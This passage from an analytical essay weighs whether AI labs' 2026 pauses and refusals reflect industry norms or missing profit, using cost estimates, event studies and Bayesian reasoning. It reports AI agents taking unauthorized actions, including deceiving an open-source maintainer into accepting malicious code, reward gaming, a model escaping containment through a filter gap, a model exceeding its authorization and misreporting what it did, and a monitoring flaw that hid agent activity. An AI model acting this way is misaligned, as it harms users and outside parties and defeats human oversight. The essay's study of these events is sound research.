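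Anthropic's accidents were still serious. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the British institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent used made-up identities to try to persuade the person in charge of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute had given the models internet access on purpose and switched off their usual safeguards.

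OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards during development for a Critical model. This accounts well for the restrictions on Astra from August 7, but less well for the two-week pause, which OpenAI later described in *Path to Astra* (2026) as a response to the break-in. In February, Anthropic had removed its promise to pause. It also had less new capability to respond to. In its risk report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company described its best internal model as only "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

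Anthropic had also done some of the work earlier. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. If this preparation was as thorough as Anthropic says, the company had fewer repairs to make in August. But it admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, and that it had not monitored most tests as they ran.

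OpenAI announced the larger pause even though it was behind Anthropic, and a company that is behind should be more tempted to keep going. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter and its operating loss was $12.3 billion, while Anthropic's revenue was over $11.5 billion, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

The accidents and the amount of repair work explain most of the split, and OpenAI's rule explains the extra restrictions on Astra. The companies could have held the same norms and still acted as they did.

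### What OpenAI gave up

The two-week pause probably cost OpenAI little in lost sales. Altman said that releases planned for the near future would go ahead and that the pause would affect later ones. Suppose a later model arrives two weeks late and would have added 10 percent to revenue, the same share as in the estimate for Mythos Preview. At OpenAI's second-quarter rate of $26.8 billion a year, the loss is

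0.10 × $26.8 billion × 14/365 ≈ $100 million.

Monitoring may be the greater sacrifice because OpenAI has to pay for it as long as it keeps the system. OpenAI also wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total.

OpenAI's statement of August 7 is better evidence of constraint than the pause. Despite the pressure Karnofsky described to rate models as safe, OpenAI reported the possibility the day after reaching its conclusion, without waiting for clearer results, and accepted the restrictions that followed. A company that felt bound by its published framework was perhaps twice as likely to do this as one that did not. The ratio is no higher because California law requires OpenAI to follow its framework, and concealing a second danger so soon after the break-in would have been very risky.

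OpenAI also decided for itself when the restrictions were no longer needed. On September 1, 25 days after the first warning, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The framework delayed Astra, but OpenAI never had to choose between following the framework and selling the model.

### Causes other than a norm

Several ordinary causes could have produced these pauses, and each fits some of them better than others.

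| Cause | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face break-in | The timing of OpenAI's first pause | Anthropic's delay in November, which followed no known new incident |
| Liability | Repairs after models had entered other people's systems | Holding back a model that has harmed nobody |
| Expected regulation | Public steps taken while officials were writing rules | Anthropic's undisclosed pause |
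| Staff departures | OpenAI's wish to show its researchers that it took safety seriously | Which work it chose to stop |
| Coming share sales | Reassuring announcements in August | Anthropic's announcement in November, after it had sold its shares |
| Models too unreliable to sell | OpenAI's dropped release | A delay in training a model that does not exist yet |

Officials were designing a federal review process for new models in August and had briefed companies on it that week. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. A second break-in could have led to stricter rules and frightened investors, so each had a selfish reason to prevent one.

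The risk of losing staff is only partly an alternative to the norm as an explanation for the pause. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other safety leaders. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. As with recruitment at Anthropic, the threat of departures belongs in N only if those researchers would have left because they thought the company ought to slow down.

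Safety may also have been a cover story. 刘 reports that some people online wondered whether laboratories would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a failed run. But OpenAI restarted its large run ten days after announcing that it was on hold, which would be a little less likely if the run had failed for technical reasons.

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed an open letter that summer, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of advanced AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The letter probably did not cause the pauses, although some people in the industry credited it with them. The accidents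 prompted the letter, and both companies say they began stopping work right after the accidents.

The letter shows that many people wanted a rule. It is weaker evidence that they already held companies to one, because they asked for a mechanism that would cover everybody and did not say when a company should stop on its own. By Jurkovich's standard, nobody could have used the letter to identify a violator. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Nolan. He welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

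### The second pause and the dropped release

OpenAI paused a second time after an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20. The model had found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. Almost any company would stop work after both its containment and its kill switch failed, so this pause is very weak evidence of a norm.

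The release that OpenAI scrapped later that month, reported in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), is harder to explain. The concerns were whether the model stayed within what users had authorized and whether it accurately reported what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it peculiar that anyone would debate the decision.

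The comparison supports the missing-profit explanation. People who let a model handle their files and accounts don't want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The expected gain V may therefore have been low, and a carmaker would not need a norm to keep a product that customers don't want off the market.

But GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on general sale since July, had a related fault. OpenAI tested it on very hard hacking tasks with decoy targets that the model could attack instead of solving the task. Without its normal safeguards, Sol attacked the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. So a tendency to break limits under pressure had not stopped OpenAI from selling a model. OpenAI may have raised its standard after the break-in, or the dropped model may have misbehaved in ordinary use, where customers would notice. Baronchelli said that OpenAI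 had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

The test results and the date OpenAI set the passing score would help show whether the rule caused the pause. If OpenAI set the score before testing and the model narrowly failed, the rule probably did. If customers who tried the model early had already rejected it, OpenAI would probably have paused anyway.

### Anthropic's delay in November

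Anthropic's chief executive announced its delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei (2026) argues there that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry needs to slow down. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, notes that the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. The separate pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported affects models that Anthropic could otherwise sell sooner.

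The explanations that fit the August pause mostly do not fit Anthropic's delay. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's policy did not require it, so the company held back without having committed to do so.

Six weeks is a long time by the industry's standards. Amodei pointed out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. For a company with a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. Anthropic had told investors that its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. If the next model would add 10 percent, the delay would cost

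0.10 × $65 billion × 42/365 ≈ $750 million.

The figure would be higher if customers left for a better model and did not return, and lower if Anthropic used the idle computers to serve customers.

People had been condemning Anthropic in the weeks before the essay. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presents part of Amodei's plan as a response to such concerns. This disapproval is direct evidence that N was above zero.

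Amodei also called for new laws, including mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the speed of development. He said Anthropic's own measures demonstrated that it believed in those principles. A company might slow down to influence Congress by setting an example or because it felt it ought to, so the delay alone hardly favors either explanation.

Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, though it would apparently accept a much longer one if its rivals had to wait too. This fits a norm strong enough to make a company accept a short delay, but not one long enough to put it far behind its rivals.

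The essay also gives an example of the pressure on competitors that Amodei had described to Bloomberg. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. If such practices help Anthropic recruit, it gives up less by adopting them than the $750 million suggests.

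### Testing the cost with the share price

Anthropic was by then a public company, so its share price offers another way to estimate what the delay cost. Its shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. They closed 15.9 percent higher, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If investors thought the delay would make the company more valuable, it may not have been a sacrifice.

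Economists test such claims with an event study. They estimate how a share would have moved on an ordinary day, given what the rest of the market did, and subtract that from how it actually moved:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the exchange where Anthropic is listed, rose 1.45 percent that day. If Anthropic's shares normally moved in line with the index, their abnormal return was about 14.4 percent.

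The next step is to ask whether chance could have produced a move this large. Researchers usually measure a share's ordinary swings over 100 or more trading days before the event. Anthropic's shares started trading on November 19, so there were only five daily changes to measure. One was a rise of 10.98 percent on November 27, the last trading day before the essay (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026)). On December 2 the shares rose 5.7 percent in under an hour, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) listed no company announcement that would explain it.

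Suppose the standard deviation of the abnormal return, a measure of its typical daily swing, is 6 percent. The table shows how large a move must be for chance alone to produce one at least that large, in either direction, less than 5 percent of the time.

| Record used to estimate the 6 percent | Size of move needed | 7 percent at the open | 14.4 percent at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many months of trading | about 12 percent | Too small | Large enough |
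| Five day-to-day changes | about 18 percent | Too small | Too small |

The bar is higher with five changes because the estimate of 6 percent could easily be wrong. On these figures, the effect of the day's news could have been anything from a loss of about 4 percent to a gain of about 33 percent. (The comparison is only rough for the opening move, which didn't cover a full day.)

Even a move that was clearly too large for chance could have had another cause, because a great deal happened at once:

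- Anthropic published results on cryptography the same day. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, connects a jump of 8 to 12 percent in several cybersecurity companies' shares with reports of the findings. Rumors had circulated over the weekend, so even the opening price may have reflected them.
- Amodei proposed legislation in the same essay. Investors may have thought that mandatory tests would burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic.
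- The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, and some buyers may simply have thought them cheap.
- Investors already knew that Amodei favored a slowdown, because he had called for one in September. An event study measures only the part of the news that surprises them.

Minute-by-minute prices might separate some of these causes if each piece of news came out at a different time. They could not separate the delay from the proposed legislation, because investors read about both in the same essay.

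The expected cost of the delay is also too small for this method to detect. Anthropic was worth about $1.23 trillion before the announcement, so a loss of the estimated $750 million would lower its share price by 0.06 percent, a hundredth of the assumed daily swing. Its value instead rose by about $190 billion, roughly 250 times the estimated cost. If the delay caused that rise, investors were reacting to something worth much more than six weeks of sales. They may have concluded, for example, that a company willing to wait must be further ahead than they had thought.

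### What a real gain would imply

Suppose that better data showed that the delay really had raised Anthropic's value. Let G be the amount by which holding back makes the company more valuable. The temptation to go ahead is then no longer V − C but

V − C − G.

With V − C at $750 million, a 0.06 percent gain in the share price would be enough to remove the temptation. Anthropic would then have held back even without a norm, so its delay would not be evidence of one.

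That conclusion depends on why investors were pleased. If they expected fewer lawsuits or thefts, G is an ordinary commercial benefit. But they may have expected customers, employees and lawmakers who think a company ought to slow down to turn against one that raced ahead. That part of G is really N, as anticipated by investors. A rise in the share price can therefore mean that restraint cost the company little money, or that investors expected people to punish a company that violated the norm.

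Anthropic's executives would also have had to foresee the gain. They raised $81 billion by selling shares less than two weeks before they announced the delay. If they had expected the news to lift the price by 7 percent, they would have had a reason to announce it first, which could have brought in about $5.7 billion more. They may not have decided on the delay by then, or may have worried about legal limits on what a company can say while selling shares. Still, the order of events is weak evidence that they did not delay the model to please investors.

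The jump may affect other companies regardless of its cause. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and its executives could conclude that investors reward a pause. If they announced one just before the sale, that pause would be weaker evidence of a norm than Anthropic's was, even if they were wrong about what caused the jump.

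## What separates norm-driven restraint from missing profit across the cases

The estimated cost of restraint ranges from almost nothing for GPT-2 to about $5 billion for a year's pause at Anthropic. The table lists these estimates with the best evidence in each case. Ratios in the last column compare a norm, or the concern named there, only with the rival explanation in the same row.

| Case | Size of the temptation | How well it is known | Strongest rival explanation | Most telling evidence | How far the evidence favors a norm |
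|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Large in Korea, small by 1991 | Fairly well, from archives | Fear of a wider war or a precedent | Dulles's private complaint in 1953 | Strongly that it existed, moderately that it changed decisions |
| Poison gas, 1939–1945 | Small in Europe, large on the Pacific islands | Fairly well, from military tests | Fear of retaliation | Roosevelt's veto over Iwo Jima | Weakly |
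| IMF Article VIII | Large when a country ran short of dollars | Indirectly, from economic data | Selection | An effect of signing that survives most corrections | Moderately for signing, hardly at all for a norm behind it |
| Responsible Care | The cost of cleaning up | Poorly | No extra restraint to explain | Members improved more slowly than other companies | Against |
| OpenAI's adult mode | Unknown | Poorly | Unready product, little profit | A senior employee's resignation | Hardly at all |
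| GPT-2 | Very small | Roughly | Publicity | A 2018 charter that foresaw less publishing | 2 or 3 to 1 for real concern, but no norm existed yet |
| Amazon's face recognition | About $1.5 million a year, at most perhaps $150 million | Roughly, from one customer's bill | Fear of new laws | Amazon stopped when public opinion changed, though police sales were no smaller than before | At most 2 to 1 |
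| White House commitments | Near zero for many promises | Poorly | Selection | Lower scores on costly promises | Hardly at all |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | About $5 billion for a year | Illustrative estimate | No pause to explain | Anthropic rewrote the promise before it had to pause | Against |
| Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 | Unknown, far below a pause | Poorly | Reassuring business customers | Karnofsky's account | About 3 to 1 |
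| Anthropic's military limits | Up to about $610 million | Contract price known, wider losses guessed | Bargaining, or fear of an accident | Refusal under threat | About 5 to 1 for a moral objection, which others may not have shared |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About $345 million | Illustrative estimate | Scarce computing power | Later sale of one model on two sets of terms | 2 to 1 for concern about misuse in April, 10 to 1 from June |
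| GPT-5.6 | 13 days of general sales | Poorly | Government pressure | OpenAI's complaint about the process | 5 to 1 against |
| OpenAI's August pause | About $100 million, plus monitoring | Illustrative estimate | Repairs after the break-in | Prompt report that Astra might be Critical | About 2 to 1 |
| Anthropic's November delay | About $750 million | Illustrative estimate | Influence on Congress | No incident or rule required it | About even |

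Missing profit is a serious explanation for restraint mainly where companies gave up little money, as with IBM's exit from face recognition and the White House promises that already served the signatories' interests. By 2026 AI companies were giving up sums large enough to make it implausible. But a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars also draws in governments, investors and legislators, who can each give a company another reason to hold back, so showing that a norm was responsible has not become easier.

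The best private evidence is among the oldest, and historians waited 43 years to read Dulles's full remark. For most of the recent AI cases, the estimate of how much a developer stood to gain by ignoring the norm depends on an assumed share of revenue, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

### Which evidence discriminates best

Much of the evidence shows only that a norm exists. The list below ranks seven kinds of evidence by how well they show that a company held back because of a norm and not because it saw no profit. The ratios are rough values for a typical case.

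1. A documented offer refused, about 12 to 1. The offer puts a price on the act, and a company that had held back only for lack of profit would normally accept.
2. Restraint that outlasts a rise in profit, perhaps 8 to 1. This works like a refused offer, but outsiders usually infer the rise from a competitor's sales, and the company may not have expected to earn as much.
3. Private deliberation that cites the norm, perhaps 5 to 1. People have less reason to pretend among colleagues. They may still go ahead, as Eisenhower's council was prepared to do within two months of Dulles's complaint.
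4. Different choices under the same demand, perhaps 3 to 1. The comparison holds the buyer and the moment roughly constant, but one company may simply have less to gain than another.
5. Reactions to breaches, perhaps 2 to 1. These are the best evidence that a norm exists, but a company can expect condemnation and decide that the profit is worth it.
6. Compliance scores, little better than even. A company can score well by signing up to what it already does.
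7. Public statements, about 1.2 to 1. Almost any company that holds back will say that it did so for good reasons.

The order can change with the details. OpenAI's complaint about the GPT-5.6 process was a public statement, yet it was good evidence because the company gave up credit for caution by making it. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend using the fact that a particular person made a statement as the evidence, rather than its content. If a president's adviser says that Congress passed a pension reform because of the president's speeches, a researcher should ask how likely the adviser would be to say so if the speeches had worked, and how likely if the president's staff had bribed the legislators.

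Weak evidence can also add up. Four independent pieces of evidence that each favor a norm by 2 to 1 together favor it by 16 to 1, which is stronger evidence than a typical refused offer provides.

### The military refusal worked through

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best AI case for a full calculation because it has the best records. Fairfield and Charman advise listing every explanation before assigning any probabilities, then giving them equal starting probabilities unless there is good reason not to. They criticize Andrew Bennett for not doing this in his analysis of the nuclear taboo. Bennett found the taboo, deterrence and lack of military usefulness about equally plausible at first glance, but he gave the taboo 40 percent and the other two 60 percent between them, rather than giving each of the three a third.

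Five explanations for Anthropic's refusal start at 20 percent each:

- Moral objection: people at Anthropic, or people whose opinion it cared about, thought the two uses wrong.
- No profit: the company had nothing to gain by agreeing.
- Publicity: it wanted to be seen refusing. A Pentagon memo accused it of exploiting the talks for its "own public relations".
- Bargaining: it expected the Pentagon to give way.
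- Fear of an accident: it worried about the damage to its business if Claude failed.

Anthropic refused to drop either limit although Hegseth had threatened much wider losses, and it held out after the sanctions began. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems if it preferred another supplier. A company that was counting on the Pentagon's need for Claude would weaken its own position by making it easier for the Pentagon to switch, though the offer could have been a bluff.

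Each number in the first three rows below is a judgment of how likely the evidence would be if that column's explanation were true.

| | Moral objection | No profit | Publicity | Bargaining | Fear of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to drop either limit under threat | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Offered to help the Pentagon switch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Held out after the sanctions | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
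| Product of the three | 0.18 | 0.0075 | 0.032 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
| Final probability (rounded) | 61% | 3% | 11% | 13% | 13% |

Fear of an accident gets only 0.15 in the first row because it explains the limit on weapons much better than the limit on surveillance. Dividing each product by the sum of all five, 0.2945, gives the final probabilities.

The evidence favors a moral objection over missing profit by 0.18 to 0.0075, or 24 to 1, far short of the ratio of about 1,000 that Fairfield and Charman suggest for decisive evidence. The probability of missing profit drops to 3 percent, but the probability that something other than a moral objection explains the refusal is still 39 percent. Someone who compared a moral objection only with missing profit would have put the probability of a moral objection at 96 percent.

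### Changing the numbers

Other people would choose different numbers. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes giving a range of ratios and checking whether the evidence still favors the main explanation under the most demanding assumptions. The next table shows a simpler check, which varies the starting probability of a moral objection and makes the evidence fit all four rival explanations twice or half as well as before. The rivals share the remaining starting probability equally.

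| Starting probability of a moral objection | Evidence fits the rivals twice as well | Original numbers | Evidence fits the rivals half as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 41% | 58% |
| 20% | 44% | 61% | 76% |
| 50% | 76% | 86% | 93% |

The estimate for a moral objection ranges from 26 to 93 percent, so the figure of 61 percent deserves little weight. The estimate for missing profit stays below 5 percent in all nine cells. People who disagree about Anthropic's motives can therefore still agree that it had profit to lose.

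### Counting the same evidence twice

Anthropic explained its position in emails to the Pentagon, a January essay, its February 26 statement, a leaked message to staff, and court declarations. Suppose any one of these would be 1.5 times as likely under a moral objection as under each rival explanation. Counting all five as separate evidence would multiply the odds of a moral objection by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise its probability from 61 to 92 percent.

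But anyone who had read the emails would have expected the later explanations to match them, whatever the real motive. Once the first explanation has counted for 1.5, the others should count for almost nothing, so the correct result is about 70 percent. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an interview that repeats a story from an earlier newspaper article. The interviewee may have learned the story from the article, so the interview adds less than it seems to.

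The same mistake can occur when weighing conduct. A company that has refused once under threat is more likely to keep refusing, whichever of the five reasons is behind the refusal. The third row of the calculation therefore gives holding out after the sanctions a ratio of only 2 to 1 against missing profit, which brings the total to 24 to 1 in favor of a moral objection. Counting it as a second refusal worth another 12 to 1 would bring the total to 144 to 1.

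### From a moral objection to a norm

The 61 percent still has to be divided between a shared norm and Anthropic's own conviction. The criticism of OpenAI's and Google's Pentagon deals is perhaps twice as likely if the objection that moved Anthropic was widely shared (0.8 against 0.4). But all three competitors with contracts of the same size accepted the Pentagon's terms, which is less likely if the objection was widely shared (0.3 against 0.7). Together these give

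(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.86.

Starting from even odds, that leaves a probability of about 28 percent for a shared norm and 33 percent for Anthropic's own conviction. The refusal is much stronger evidence that Anthropic gave something up than that the AI industry has a norm against these uses.

### A procedure for the next case

Researchers made most of these judgments more difficult by starting after the decision, when they already knew how it had turned out. For the next case they could work in this order:

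1. Save the exact text of the commitment, with its date and every earlier version. Companies rewrite their policies, and they don't always mark the changes.
2. Estimate the expected profit before the company decides, as a range, and subtract the ordinary costs. Later figures can mislead. In September 2026 Anthropic was saying that the Pentagon's designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters, but in February it could only guess.
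3. List the possible explanations and write down what each one predicts, with probabilities. Include at least one result that would count against a norm.
4. Log every occasion on which the company could have done what the norm forbids, including those on which it went ahead. Three refused contracts look impressive until the log shows 37 similar ones that the company accepted.
5. After the decision, group related evidence before multiplying any ratios.
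6. Check again when conditions change, for example when the price rises, a competitor takes the lead, a law lapses or the staff who objected leave.

Researchers can try this on Anthropic's postponed training run, now due to start in January 2027. By the earlier estimate, each further day of waiting would cost roughly $18 million. If the company feels obliged to make its models secure first, it should keep waiting until that work is finished, even if a competitor pulls ahead. If it mainly wants to influence Congress, its timing should follow the progress of legislation. If it is waiting because its computers earn more by serving customers, it should start when new capacity arrives. Researchers can write these predictions down now, before anyone knows the result.

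### What auditors and embedded evaluators can see

Outsiders can't complete all these steps alone, because the companies hold the profit forecasts, the offers they declined, the minutes of launch meetings, their lawyers' advice and the drafts of their safety rules.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors check companies' safety and security claims using confidential material, including governance records, staff interviews and data on how a company divides its computing power. Governance records could show whether staff objected before executives made a decision or only afterward. Data on computing power could show whether a company that announced a pause left its computers idle or moved them to more profitable work.

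Auditors would still have to trust the company to some extent. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The lowest level matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR evaluator spent three weeks in March 2026 testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting made the company's systems misclassify the agents' activity, so monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

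Outside evaluators' access has varied. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but could not query the model involved. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, which will put six evaluators inside OpenAI for four months to look for models that undermine human control. OpenAI agreed that these evaluators could publicly explain the limits of their work.

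These projects examine AI systems rather than executives' reasons. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could later check whether companies keep promises to slow development. Evaluators who attend meetings and read internal messages could also record which objections executives had heard, what profit they expected, and whether the safety team could really delay a launch.

The terms of an evaluator's contract matter as much as the evaluator's access. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could let a company withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. If companies with embarrassing results used such clauses, the published reports would make the industry look better than it is. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on what they find.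 Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

### What whistleblowers and courts can reveal

Whistleblowers can disclose what a company would hide from an auditor, such as a secret sale or a threshold that it moved after seeing a test result. But people rarely risk their careers to report that their employer turned down a lucrative contract. Whistleblowers are therefore better at exposing false restraint than at confirming real restraint. Their silence is weak evidence that a company kept its word, and it counts as evidence only if many employees would have known about a breach and could have reported it safely.

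Courts can force the release of documents that people wrote without expecting outsiders to read them. Emails from Anthropic's lawsuit showed that its dispute with the Pentagon was about guardrails, not access, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The Intercept sued to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which Biddle used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

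The evidence from lawsuits is also incomplete. The emails between Amodei and the Pentagon come from the government's files, so they show what Amodei told a negotiator but not what Anthropic's executives told one another about money. The leaked staff message is closer to private deliberation, but Amodei reportedly sent it the day after the refusal, when he had reason to encourage his employees.

Courts may also demand an auditor's work. Charnock and colleagues cite an order that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Companies that fear such orders may write less down or give auditors less access. Evaluators and companies can agree in advance to ask courts to keep sensitive material confidential. This would protect trade secrets and preserve the record.

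### When a strong norm leaves no record

A norm can be so strong that no customer asks a company to break it and no executive objects to it. Because this leaves no refusals on record, a search for refused offers would miss the norms that work best.

Suppose a company's planning documents never mention some product. The probability of that silence might be about 0.9 whether a strong norm ruled the product out or nobody saw any profit in it, so the silence doesn't help us tell which explanation is right.

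A company's silence about a product becomes informative once other evidence shows that the product would be profitable. If a competitor were making good money from it, a company with no norm against it would probably at least discuss it, and its probability of staying silent might drop to 0.2. The ratio in favor of a norm would then be 4.5. The ratio would be lower if the company lacked the staff or technology to make the product.

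Researchers can also look for people who have not yet absorbed the norm. A new manager or a foreign customer may suggest what everyone else avoids, and colleagues' reactions will show whether they find the idea shocking or just unprofitable. Powell's answer to the defense secretary in 1991 was a reaction of this kind. Records from the years when the norm was forming may also help, because people were still arguing about it. Where none of this evidence exists, researchers should leave the case unresolved, because an empty log is not evidence against a norm.

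### When companies stage the evidence

Companies can also prepare for these tests. An executive who knows that auditors value private messages can write a memo about the company's values and file it where auditors will look. Suppose the probability of finding such a memo is 0.5 at a company with a norm and 0.1 at a company without one, a ratio of 5. If companies without a norm learn to write these memos too, the second probability might rise to 0.4, and the ratio would drop to 1.25.

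A costly refusal is harder to fake than a cheap one because the company loses the money whatever its motive. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue could turn down a $1 million contract and gain more than that from favorable news coverage. Researchers should therefore compare the sum refused with the likely value of the publicity, and ask the buyer who approached whom.

It is safer to rely on older documents than on new ones, and on evidence that evaluators choose than on evidence that a company offers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and protect those criteria against gaming. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments, which would give a company less time to prepare, as one option for embedded evaluators.

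The procedure for new cases has the same weakness, since a company that reads the published predictions learns what to imitate. Researchers could instead deposit their predictions with an independent archive and release them only after the company has decided. The deposit would still prove that the predictions were written in advance, and the company would not know which of its actions the researchers planned to count as evidence.
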